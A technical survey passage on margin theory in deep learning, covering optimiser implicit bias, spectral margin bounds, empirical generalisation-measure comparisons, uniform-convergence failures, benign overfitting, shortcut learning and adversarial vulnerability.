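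Weight decay also prevents the limit, because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and so stops the weights from growing for ever. If the decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ and Adam's own step is at most η, no weight can stay above 1/λ in absolute value. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that the limit points of AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, meet the KKT conditions for minimising the loss subject to a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. AdamW still has the geometry of sign descent, but it minimises the loss within a box instead of maximising a margin. Wu and colleagues leave weight decay out of their analysis of Muon, although developers added it when they scaled Muon up to large language models.

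Most of the theorems also assume that every step uses the whole training set, while real runs use small random batches. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed data sets on which Adam, even without ε, reaches the Euclidean margin when it processes one example at a time and the ℓ∞ margin when it processes all of them together. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, reaches the ℓ∞ margin for any batch size.

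The theory is therefore most relevant to small classifiers trained long after they fit their data. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks on 2,048 digit images until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, with a falling learning rate and a negligible ε. Normalised gradient descent produced the largest Euclidean margin, Signum and Adam the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. They call it an open question when and how an informed choice among these optimisers improves generalisation.

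## Whether margins account for the generalisation of deep networks, 2017 to 2026

The theorems on implicit bias show that training tends to raise certain margins in certain networks, but not that networks with larger margins make fewer errors on new data. Since 2017, researchers have studied that relationship by proving error bounds that depend on a deep network's margin and by measuring margins in thousands of trained networks.

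### A margin bound for deep networks

A multiclass network gives each class a score, and the margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Larger weights can raise this margin without changing any prediction, as in a linear classifier. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound is therefore valid only if it divides the margin by a quantity that grows with it.

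Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, divided it by a measure of how strongly the network can amplify its input. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, its largest stretch factor. ReLUs never push two vectors further apart. If two inputs are a distance t apart, the outputs of an L-layer network are therefore at most Pt apart, where

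P = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L.

An input with margin γ must then move by at least γ/(√2P) before the predicted class changes. The √2 appears because the margin is a difference between two outputs. Dividing γ/P by the radius R gives a number that stays the same when the data or any layer is rescaled, as γ/R does for a linear classifier with w of length 1.

Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ above 0 satisfy

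error ≤ margin loss at γ + Õ( RS/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the network's width. S is the spectral complexity,

S = P × [ (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (a_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2),

and aᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in layer i. With one layer and one unit, S is just ‖w‖, and the result is the linear uniform bound again, apart from constants and logarithms. In the full theorem, aᵢ can instead measure the distance from a reference matrix chosen in advance. For a ResNet, the identity matrix is a sensible choice because of the skip connections.

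The proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Each later layer can multiply the resulting error by up to its spectral norm, which is how P enters the bound. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that the Rademacher complexity of all networks with a given limit on P grows at least in proportion to that limit, so any uniform bound for this class must depend on P.

P can still greatly overstate how much a particular network stretches its inputs. Suppose ten layers alternate between the matrices diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2). Every spectral norm is 2, so P is 1,024, but the network never stretches an input by more than a factor of 32, because only every other layer doubles a given coordinate.

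Gradient flow increases a margin normalised by ‖θ‖^L rather than P. Since P is at most (‖θ‖²/L)^(L/2), γ/P is at least L^(L/2) times that normalised margin. Training therefore raises a lower bound on γ/P, but it may also change the other factor in S.

### Real and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones, using plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay or normalisation layers. The two networks' raw margins had similar distributions, but after division by RS/√n, the margins were clearly smaller with random labels. The bound is therefore higher for the network that has only memorised its labels, whereas a bound based on the number of weights is the same for both.

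The normalised margins also reflected the difficulty of other tasks. They were far larger for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10, although when both datasets had random labels, the digits had slightly smaller margins. Margins for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network's test error on CIFAR-100 was high.

The weights kept growing during training, but the distribution of normalised margins settled. Weight decay had no visible effect on this distribution. In a separate check, Bartlett and colleagues added noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, and 5.86% of the predicted labels changed. The same noise changed 0.04% of the predicted labels for images with large margins.

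However, real and random labels are an extreme contrast. A measure that separates networks trained on real labels from those trained on random labels may still be unable to rank two networks that both learned from real labels, which someone choosing between networks would need it to do.

### Why the bounds exceed 1

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound by a shorter route:

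1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the noise matrix in layer i has spectral norm uᵢ, no larger than sᵢ/L, the output changes by at most 2.72 × RP(u₁/s₁ + … + u_L/s_L).
2. Choose σ so that this change is below γ/4 at least half the time. A larger margin or a smaller P leaves room for more noise.
3. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem, which compares the noisy network with pure noise centred on zero. The comparison costs ‖θ‖²/(2σ²), so a network that tolerates more noise has a lower bound.

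With h units per layer, and writing fᵢ for the Frobenius norm of layer i, the amount added to the margin loss is about

(RP/γ) × L√h × √(f₁²/s₁² + … + f_L²/s_L²) / √n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues later tightened their own bound, and it is now never worse than this one, up to logarithms.

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. Suppose a network has five 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrices whose singular values are all 1, and the margin γ is as large as R. RP/γ is then 1, close to the best possible case. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the expression above is still 50, and it falls below 1 only after 125 million examples. Including the constants from the proof of Neyshabur and colleagues raises that number to about 17 trillion.

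A bound that counts weights does better here, because it needs only 25 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neyshabur and colleagues show that their bound improves on it only if fᵢ/sᵢ is well below √(h/L), meaning that each matrix stretches a few directions much more than the rest. If fᵢ²/sᵢ² were 20 instead of 1,000, the expression would fall from 50 to 7. But such matrices also tend to make P overstate the network's real amplification, because the directions one layer stretches most may not be the ones the next layer stretches most.

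Some error bounds for networks fall below 1. Neyshabur and colleagues cite one that Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated in 2017 by numerically optimising a PAC-Bayes bound. Their guarantee applies to a network with random noise in its weights, not to the original network.

### Predicting the gap from margins

A bound that is far too high might still rank networks correctly, as R²/γ² did for support vector machines. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) studied how well margins predict the gap between training and test accuracy, without requiring a guarantee.

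They measured distances to the boundary at the input and at three hidden layers, treating the rest of the network as a classifier that acts on the layer's output. The exact distance is too hard to compute, so they used

(difference between the two top scores) / (length of the gradient of that difference),

which is exact when the scores are linear. They divided each distance by the overall spread of the layer's outputs, because otherwise anyone could enlarge the margins at a layer by scaling the weights before it up and those after it down. Five statistics, such as the median and the quartiles, summarised the distances at each layer. A linear formula then predicted the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

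The networks were 216 convolutional networks and 216 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. The score was R² (unrelated to the radius R), the share of the variation in the gap that the formula accounts for. Adjusted for the number of statistics, it was 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97 for the three groups, respectively. The table gives the scores on networks held out of the fit.

| Margins used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
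| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four layers, normalised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer, normalised | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

Hidden layers clearly helped for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, where no single layer did nearly as well as all four together. Jiang and colleagues also found that the distribution of the margins was more useful than its extremes, which fits what Schapire and colleagues had concluded about boosting.

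These are the strongest results in favour of margins in deep networks, but the formula had up to 21 coefficients fitted to networks of the same kind. The networks also differed in ways that make the gap easier to predict. Some of the convolutional networks had 20% of their training labels corrupted, and others had such strong weight decay that they could not fit the training set. The margins may partly have reflected how well each network fitted its data.

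*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports a similar link in 100 convolutional networks that differed in the size of their initial weights. Networks with a larger area under the curve of sorted margins had lower test errors. However, the size of the initial weights was the only setting varied, so it could have caused both the larger margins and the lower errors.

### Two large comparisons

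A year later, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a more controlled test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings, including depth, width, dropout and learning rate, with three choices for each. This gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained every network to about the same loss, 0.01, and compared more than 40 generalisation measures.

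Their main score was Kendall's τ. It compares every pair of networks and reflects how often the one with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap. A score of 1 means the order is always right, −1 that it is always wrong, and 0 that it is no better than chance. A measure can score well by tracking a single influential setting, so they also calculated Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in just one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. A measure that tracks depth and is otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of 0.11.

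| Measure | τ | Pairs in the right order | Ψ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.12 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Spectral bound of the 2017 kind | −0.54 | 23% | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | −0.26 | 37% | −0.34 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.07 | 54% | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% | 0.31 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 74% | 0.52 |

The path norm is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the squared weights along each path. The sharpness measure depends on how much the weights can change, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%.

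The spectral bound predicted generalisation worse than guessing. Deeper networks generalised better in this collection, but each extra layer adds a factor to P, and among networks that differed only in depth, τ was −0.91. Dropout caused a similar problem because it usually reduced the generalisation gap while increasing the norms.

The weak score of the margin is harder to interpret. The measure was the 10th percentile of the raw output margins on the training set, and all the networks had nearly the same loss. With two classes and a loss of exactly 0.01 on every example, every margin would be 4.6, so the measure could not distinguish one network from another. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the normalised margins at hidden layers that had done so well in 2018. Even so, the direction of the link varied, as the margin was a good guide to generalisation when only depth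 changed (0.76) but misleading when only dropout changed (−0.59).

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a measure meant to explain generalisation should not fail badly under any particular change. They trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with ten random starts for each of 1,000 combinations of settings, and discarded 300 that did not fit the data well enough. They compared 24 measures on pairs of combinations that differed in one setting.

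They scored each measure by its sign-error, the weighted share of comparisons in which it put the generalisation gaps in the wrong order. They ignored comparisons where the difference in test error could be noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width. Every one of the 24 measures, including the inverse margin and the norms divided by the margin, had a sign-error of 100% on at least one pair of combinations. On average, the spectral measures did poorly again, while the path norm and some of the sharpness measures did well. Norms predicted the gaps best when only the learning rate changed.

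Judging a measure by its worst case over thousands of comparisons is a severe test, because a measure that is right in 99% of them gets the same score as one that is usually wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues accepted that a useful theory may have a limited range, and looked at subsets of the comparisons to find where each measure works. When only depth changed, many measures failed in most comparisons, so rare exceptions do not fully explain the poor results.

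They also explain why a valid bound can fail such a test. A support vector machine's error bound contains ‖w‖, but doubling w after training leaves the error unchanged. The norm is informative only because of how the algorithm chose w. It reflects whether the data set is easy or hard, and changing the training procedure can break that connection.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data nearly always reduces errors on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the spectral bounds also fall as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training set had an output margin of at least 10.

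The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the bounds of Bartlett et al. and Neyshabur et al. grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error fell by about 63% while the bounds rose nearly fivefold. The bounds still grew when the margin γ was larger. They scaled better with n when the batches were larger, so their growth depends on how the network is trained.

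This is a more serious fault than a large constant, because someone who used these bounds to decide whether to collect more data would have concluded that more data makes a network worse.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the uniform bound itself was the cause, and built a linear example to show how it can fail. In a version with 1,000 training examples, a few coordinates of each input contain a weak signal, 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√1,000. Another million coordinates contain Gaussian noise with a squared length of about 32. The learner takes one gradient step from zero, which makes its weight vector w the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

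On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the score, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is therefore wrong on about 1 new example in 26,000. On a training example, w contains a copy of the example's own noise, which adds another 32, so the score is about 36.

The margin bounds are too loose to predict this low error. No separator can have a margin larger than the length of the mean of the signed examples, which is about 6/√n here. R²/γ² is therefore at least 0.89n, so the leave-one-out bound for the maximum-margin classifier is at least about 89%, and the uniform bound is above 100%.

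A better description of the learner's habits might seem to be all that is missing. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that it would not be enough for any two-sided uniform bound, meaning one that limits the difference between training error and true error in both directions:

1. For each training set, make a twin by reversing the sign of the noise in every input. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the twin is just as likely to occur as the original.
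2. Train on the original and test on the twin. The noise now contributes −32 instead of +32, so every score is about −28 and the classifier gets the whole twin wrong.
3. A guarantee with confidence 1 − δ may ignore a fraction δ of training sets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier. If δ is small, some original and its twin both remain.
4. For the classifier trained on that original, the error is 100% on the twin and nearly zero on new data. A bound that covers both training sets must therefore be close to 100%.

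The argument holds even if the class contains only the classifiers the learner produces, all of which have tiny true errors. Narrowing the class further by margin or norm can't help.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and each input was labelled by the sphere it lay on. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. To make a twin of the training set, they moved each point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network got all of these new points wrong. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small distortions around the training points. The distortions rarely affect new inputs, but a uniform bound has to allow for them.

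### What the argument leaves open

The strongest objection is that the classifier's training error on the twin is far above its true error, so a guarantee that the true error is not much higher than the training error would still hold. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out a purely one-sided bound, but the standard proofs offer no easy way to get one. The linear margin bound looks one-sided, but the coin tosses in its proof are symmetric between the two directions. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, fail in the same settings.

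Another objection is that some learning problems are known to be solvable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) answers that this result concerns whether a problem can be learned under every distribution. Uniform convergence can still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution, which is the question for deep networks.

An explanation can also start from a simplified classifier. Setting the noise part of w to zero leaves only a few weights, so an ordinary bound covers the result. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, no uniform bound can extend that guarantee to the original w. It can be extended by calculating directly that the noise seldom outweighs the signal's 4 points, but this requires the distribution of the noise, which a learner normally does not know.

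Removing an example from the training set lowers its score by 32 points to about 4, but it is still classified correctly nearly every time. The leave-one-out error is therefore close to the true error, even though the margin bound is useless. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest methods based on this kind of stability as an alternative. Their theorem doesn't rule out uniform bounds for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

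### Newer networks and language models

*Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile, and the inverse margin is among those it scores. The networks are again image classifiers, including ResNets and DenseNets. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in a separate paper also given the short title *Position*, lists the 2017 spectral bound as an example of idealised theory, which often leaves its observable consequences for real networks unstated. This is a little harsh, since Bartlett and colleagues plotted the normalised margins of trained networks, but later comparisons do show that the bound's ranking carries over poorly to ordinary changes in training.

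None of the experiments above included a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, so they are at best indirect evidence about such models. The 2017 theorem doesn't apply to transformers as it stands. It assumes a network in which fixed weight matrices alternate with fixed functions, whereas attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

Margin bounds are also difficult to apply to next-word prediction. If a model's top guess is wrong for 40% of the words in its training text, the margin loss is at least 40% for every positive γ. A margin bound could then limit only the difference between training and test error. The bound also assumes that training examples are independent, but neighbouring words in a document are not, so using the number of words as n would greatly overstate the sample size.

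## When the maximum-margin classifier is not the best one, 2019 to 2026

Trained networks usually differ in several ways at once, so the effect of the margin is hard to isolate. In simpler models, researchers can calculate the maximum-margin classifier's error or compare the classifier with another one trained on the same data. Breiman had shown with arc-gv, a boosting algorithm, that a larger minimum margin can come with a higher test error. Since 2019 several groups have found similar cases for the Euclidean margin, which gradient descent favours.

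### Many dimensions

In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) let the number of dimensions p and the number of examples n grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and the probability of each label depends on the input's position along one hidden direction. In this limit, the largest margin and the test error converge to values that depend on p/n. The formulas for these values match simulations even with a few hundred dimensions.

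The table shows the formulas' results for inputs with 800 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. The labels follow a steep logistic rule, for which the lowest possible error is about 7%.

| Examples | Largest margin | Largest margin with coin-toss labels | R/(γ√n) | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.75 | 2.65 | 1.03 | 42% |
| 200 | 1.88 | 1.74 | 1.06 | 38% |
| 400 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 34% |
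| 800 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 1.31 | 28% |

Adding training examples never increases the largest margin, because each one adds a constraint, but it usually improves the classifier. Margin bounds allow for this by using R/(γ√n) instead of γ alone. Here, however, R/(γ√n) rises while the error falls. The uniform bound adds twice this quantity to the margin loss, so the bound is above 200% in every row.

The coin-toss column suggests that this happens because R/γ combines the part of the margin that reflects the labels with a part that comes from the dimension. Random vectors in 800 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a hyperplane can separate n perpendicular inputs of length R with margin R/√n whatever their labels are. The real labels give a margin only 4% larger than coin tosses do with 100 examples, but 62% larger with 800. The part that reflects the labels therefore grows relative to the rest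 as the error falls.

The margin is a better guide to error when the comparison is at a fixed size. In the simulations by Montanari and colleagues, less noisy labels gave both a larger margin and a lower error at the same n and p.

When the number of features grows, a larger margin does not always come with a lower test error. In one model the labels depend on 800 features, and the learner sees only the first p of them. With 400 examples, the test error falls as p rises towards 800 and then increases, but the margin keeps rising. In another model the classifier uses p random ReLU features, like a two-layer network that trains only its output layer. There the margin rises and the error falls as p grows, as margin theory would suggest, but the margin bound on the error never drops below 100%.

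For very large p, this second classifier predicts like a linear classifier that maximises a soft margin on the original inputs. Montanari and colleagues proved this for a Gaussian version of the features. They conjectured that it also holds for ReLU features, and their simulations supported the conjecture. Maximising a hard margin in the larger space can therefore act like tolerating mistakes in the original one.

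### Stopping before the limit

Gradient descent on separable data eventually brings the weight vector close to the maximum-margin direction, but stopping earlier may give a better classifier. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two classifiers on Gaussian inputs whose labels follow a logistic model. The labels are noisy, so no classifier is always right on new data, but the training set is still separable because the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

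A logistic classifier turns its score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), that the label is +1. It is well calibrated if these probabilities match the true ones. As w grows without limit, every predicted probability goes to 0 or 1, even for an input whose label is +1 in 70% of cases. Wu and colleagues proved that, in the limit, the average squared difference from the true probabilities stays above a positive constant and the average logistic loss on new data goes to infinity. If training stops at a suitable time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as n grows, for every problem of this kind.

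If poor calibration comes only from the length of w, rescaling w after training might fix it. The number of wrong answers depends only on the direction of w, and the direction in the limit can also be worse than the one reached by stopping early. Wu and colleagues showed that for some problems whose dimension is of order n ln n, every perfect separator needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error. Early stopping needs only polynomially many under fairly weak conditions.

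Buna, Liu and Rebeschini sharpened the comparison in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026). In their model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, and a fixed fraction of the labels, less than half, are wrong. They dropped an earlier assumption that only a few directions carry the signal.

The cost of a perfect fit has a fairly simple source:

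1. Suppose the part of w that captures the signal has length about 1. To fit the examples whose labels contradict the signal, w also needs a part v that scores at least some constant on each of them, using only noise.
2. These examples are a constant fraction of the training set, so the squares of their scores under v add up to a total of order n.
3. In d dimensions with noise of variance 1, that total is at most about (√n + √d)²‖v‖². Hence ‖v‖² is at least of order n/(√n + √d)².
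4. On new inputs, v adds random noise with variance ‖v‖² to the score. This mainly changes the answers near the best boundary, where the labels are close to a toss-up, so the error rises roughly in proportion to ‖v‖².

For d of order n ln n, every perfect separator's error therefore exceeds the lowest possible error by at least order 1/ln n. Halving this lower bound requires squaring the number of examples, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. With early stopping, if the variances of the noise fall like 1/i² from one direction to the next, the excess error shrinks like n^(−2/3), so 2.8 times as many examples are enough to halve it. Buna and colleagues proved that no learner can achieve a better rate across all problems with these variances.

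The stopping rule in their theorem is not practical because it ends training when w becomes four times as long as the best weight vector, which the learner does not know. Wu and colleagues also rely on an oracle for the stopping time. A practitioner would have to choose the stopping time with validation data, and the theorems do not cover that choice.

Margin theory never required a perfect fit to noisy labels, and early stopping has much the same effect as a soft margin. Wu and colleagues compared each stopping time with a matching penalty on ‖w‖² and found that the early-stopped and penalised solutions always point within 45 degrees of each other, with a ratio of lengths between 0.585 and 3.415. The results are evidence against using a hard margin on noisy data, but they don't contradict the older advice to balance fit and margin.

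### Wrong labels that do little harm

In step 3 above, the lower limit on ‖v‖² is roughly n/d when d is much larger than n. When d is of order n² ln n, this limit is only about 1/(n ln n), so fitting wrong labels need not do much harm. Benign overfitting means fitting noisy data perfectly while still predicting well.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* that benign overfitting occurs when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. If all the inputs have the same length, their condition is that ‖x‖² is at least 3n times the largest absolute scalar product between two different inputs. Every training example is then a support vector, and the largest of the weights αᵢ is at most three times the smallest. With 10n instead of 3n, the ratio is at most 1.25, so the maximum-margin classifier is close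 to a plain average of the signed examples.

Averaging works only if the signal is strong enough to survive it. Frei and colleagues gave two kinds of data for which it is, even if 49% of the labels are wrong:

- One coordinate with a large variance determines the true label, and a great many others have small variances. If the variances are d^(3/4) for the first coordinate and 1 for the rest, d must be at least about n⁴, and the excess error shrinks like d^(−1/4), apart from logarithms.
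- The inputs come from k nearly perpendicular clusters, each with its own true label. The number of examples must be at least of order k² ln k and the dimension at least of order n² ln n. The cluster centres must also be far enough from the origin, but not so far that inputs from the same cluster stop being nearly perpendicular.

Frei and colleagues explain their proof with two opposite clusters, which show how a classifier can fit wrong labels in its training data without making the same errors on new data. Suppose there are 100 training examples in 10 million dimensions, 20 of them wrongly labelled, with cluster centres μ and −μ of length 50 and noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. If we multiply each example by its label, 1 or −1, and add the results, the 80 correctly labelled examples each contribute μ and the other 20 each contribute −μ, so the total is 60μ plus a sum of noise vectors.

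On a new input, the signal contributes 60 × 2,500 = 150,000 to the score, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 32,000. The classifier therefore picks the wrong cluster only about once in a million inputs. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, each training example's own noise pushes its score towards its given label, here by about 10 million. This far outweighs the signal, so the classifier reproduces even the wrong training labels. If 20% of new labels are also wrong, its measured error is 20%, the lowest possible.

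Margin bounds are nearly useless on this data. The largest margin is at most the length of the average signed example, which is about 318, compared with 316 for coin-toss labels. The radius is about 3,162, so R²/γ² is about 99. The leave-one-out bound therefore allows 99 errors in 100 examples, while the actual leave-one-out error is 20%.

*Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* proves that R²/(γ²n) also bounds the average hinge loss on left-out examples. In this data set, the bound is loose for the error rate but almost exact for the hinge loss. A left-out example scores about 0.015 if its label is right and −0.015 if it is wrong, on a scale where the lowest training score is 1, so the average hinge loss is about 0.99. Four fifths of the left-out examples are on the correct side of the boundary, but so close to it that their hinge loss is almost the same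 as that of the misclassified ones.

The proof starts from the KKT conditions for the largest margin, but those conditions matter only because they force the weights αᵢ to be nearly equal. A plain average of the signed examples does as well without any optimisation.

The same argument covers some two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a slope a between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. Only the first layer is trained. Frei and colleagues showed that, for these networks, every KKT point has a linear boundary, again given by a sum of the signed examples with similar weights. Their guarantee holds when at most a fraction 0.49a² of the labels are wrong, or about 12% for a slope of ½.

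### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, mention photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the background misclassifies a cow in a desert, even though the animal's shape is enough to identify it.

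Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reduced the problem to a linear one with 300 coordinates. One coordinate is the label itself, so it classifies every example correctly. Another is 10 times a shortcut that matches the label in 90% of the training data. The remaining 298 are noise with variance 1.

They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss. It classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut matched and about 30% where it did not. On new data like the training set, its accuracy would therefore be about 84%, whereas the reliable coordinate alone would give 100%. The change in the test data makes the problem worse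 but is not its only cause.

The scale of the shortcut explains much of its appeal. A classifier that uses only the reliable coordinate needs a weight of 1 to score 1. The shortcut achieves this with a weight of 0.1, but gives the wrong answer on the mismatched examples. If there are few of these, the classifier can fit them with noise. Suppose there are 10 mismatches among 1,000 examples, and 1,000 noise coordinates:

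1. A weight of 0.23 on the shortcut adds 2.3 to the score of each matched example and subtracts 2.3 from each mismatched one.
2. Take the noise vectors of the 10 mismatched examples, multiply each by its label and by 0.0041, and add them to w. This typically raises every mismatched score by at least 3.3 and lowers no matched score by more than 1.3.
3. Every score is now at least about 1, but w has a length of only 0.47. The margin is therefore about 2.1, compared with 1 for the reliable coordinate alone.

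The hard-margin solution is at least as short, so its weight on the reliable coordinate is below 0.47, and that coordinate supplies less than half of the score required for each example. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are mismatches and both the dimension and the shortcut's scale are large enough. This can happen even with fewer weights than examples.

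Their remedy is to make the scores equal instead of maximising the lowest one. If there are more examples than weights, the only linear classifier that gives every example the same positive score uses the reliable coordinate alone. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a score passes a threshold. On several image and language tasks, these losses reduced reliance on shortcuts.

The maximum-margin classifier can ignore a shortcut. In the simplest example from Nagarajan and colleagues, the signed examples are (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first coordinate is reliable and the second is the shortcut. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives the shortcut no weight, however rarely it disagrees with the label. Gradient descent approaches this direction slowly. If the shortcut matches the label in 90% of cases, its weight under gradient flow on the average exponential loss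 settles at ln 3, or about 1.1, while the reliable weight grows only logarithmically. At time 1,000 the shortcut still contributes 17% as much as the reliable feature, and further training towards the largest margin reduces that proportion.

Real data tend to have a different geometry. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the shortest separator for a set of digit images gets longer as the set grows. Fitting only the few images whose shortcut disagrees with their label therefore takes a much shorter separator on the reliable features than fitting the whole set, and a classifier can use the shortcut for the rest. Let q be the length of the shortest reliable separator for these mismatched images, divided by the length of the one for the whole set. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the hard-margin solution is at least 1 − 2√q. With q = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6,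 so flipping the shortcut turns a score of 1 into −0.2 or lower.

They also isolated the effect of slow training in networks. They copied the matched images until these outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Copies add no new constraints, so the largest margin did not change, but the networks relied more on the shortcut.

Two recent papers study attempts to remove shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack (2026)* analyses interventions that break the link between some shortcuts and the label but miss others. In one case, an imperfect check also lets faulty examples into the training set, and the missed shortcuts still match every label. The maximum-margin classifier then uses only those shortcuts, so it is always wrong when all of them flip. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining (2025)* studies a popular repair that retrains only a network's last layer on held-out data. It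 finds that the minimum margin does not predict how well the repair works, but it also cites a 2023 proof that, under certain conditions on the tails of the data, the hard-margin classifier approaches the best possible accuracy on the worst-served group as n grows.

Classical margin bounds do not cover test data in which the shortcut has changed, so these failures do not refute them. The failures do show a drawback of using a margin that depends on how the inputs are measured. Shrinking the shortcut's coordinate would make the classifier rely on it less, but this requires knowing which coordinate to shrink.

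### Small changes to the input

A network can have a large normalised margin even though its inputs lie close to the decision boundary. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks on clustered d-dimensional data. The k cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all points in a cluster share a label. If the training set is somewhat larger than k, every KKT point of the margin problem has a low test error, however wide the network is. But when each label has a substantial fraction of the clusters, a well-chosen change of order √(d/k) flips the prediction for nearly every new input. Other networks classify the same data just as well and withstand changes of order √d.

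Two networks show why a larger margin can mean less protection. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular centres of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, half of them labelled positive.

- The first network has two hidden units without biases. One points along the sum of the positive centres and the other along the sum of the negative ones, with opposite output weights. Its normalised margin is 3.5, and each centre is 10 from the boundary.
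- The second network, which Frei and colleagues use in their proof, has one unit per cluster. Each unit has a negative bias that keeps it inactive on the other clusters. Its normalised margin is at most 0.005, but each centre is 71 from the boundary, which is halfway to the nearest centre with the opposite label.

The first network needs less total weight because 50 clusters share each unit. A vector that gives 50 perpendicular centres the same score is only √50 times as long as one that gives that score to a single centre, whereas separate units need 50 of the shorter vectors. But sharing also lets an attacker combine small changes along every centre, which together change the score a lot while moving the input only a short distance. In the second network only one unit is active near each centre, so changes along most of the other directions have no effect.

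The harmful direction depends on the clusters and their labels, not on the input or network. So the same change, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on almost every input and every KKT point. This matches the way attacks on real networks can transfer from one to another.

The normalised margin is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and for the second network the true distance is more than 14,000 times that bound. Choosing the network with the larger normalised margin would mean choosing the one that is easier to attack.
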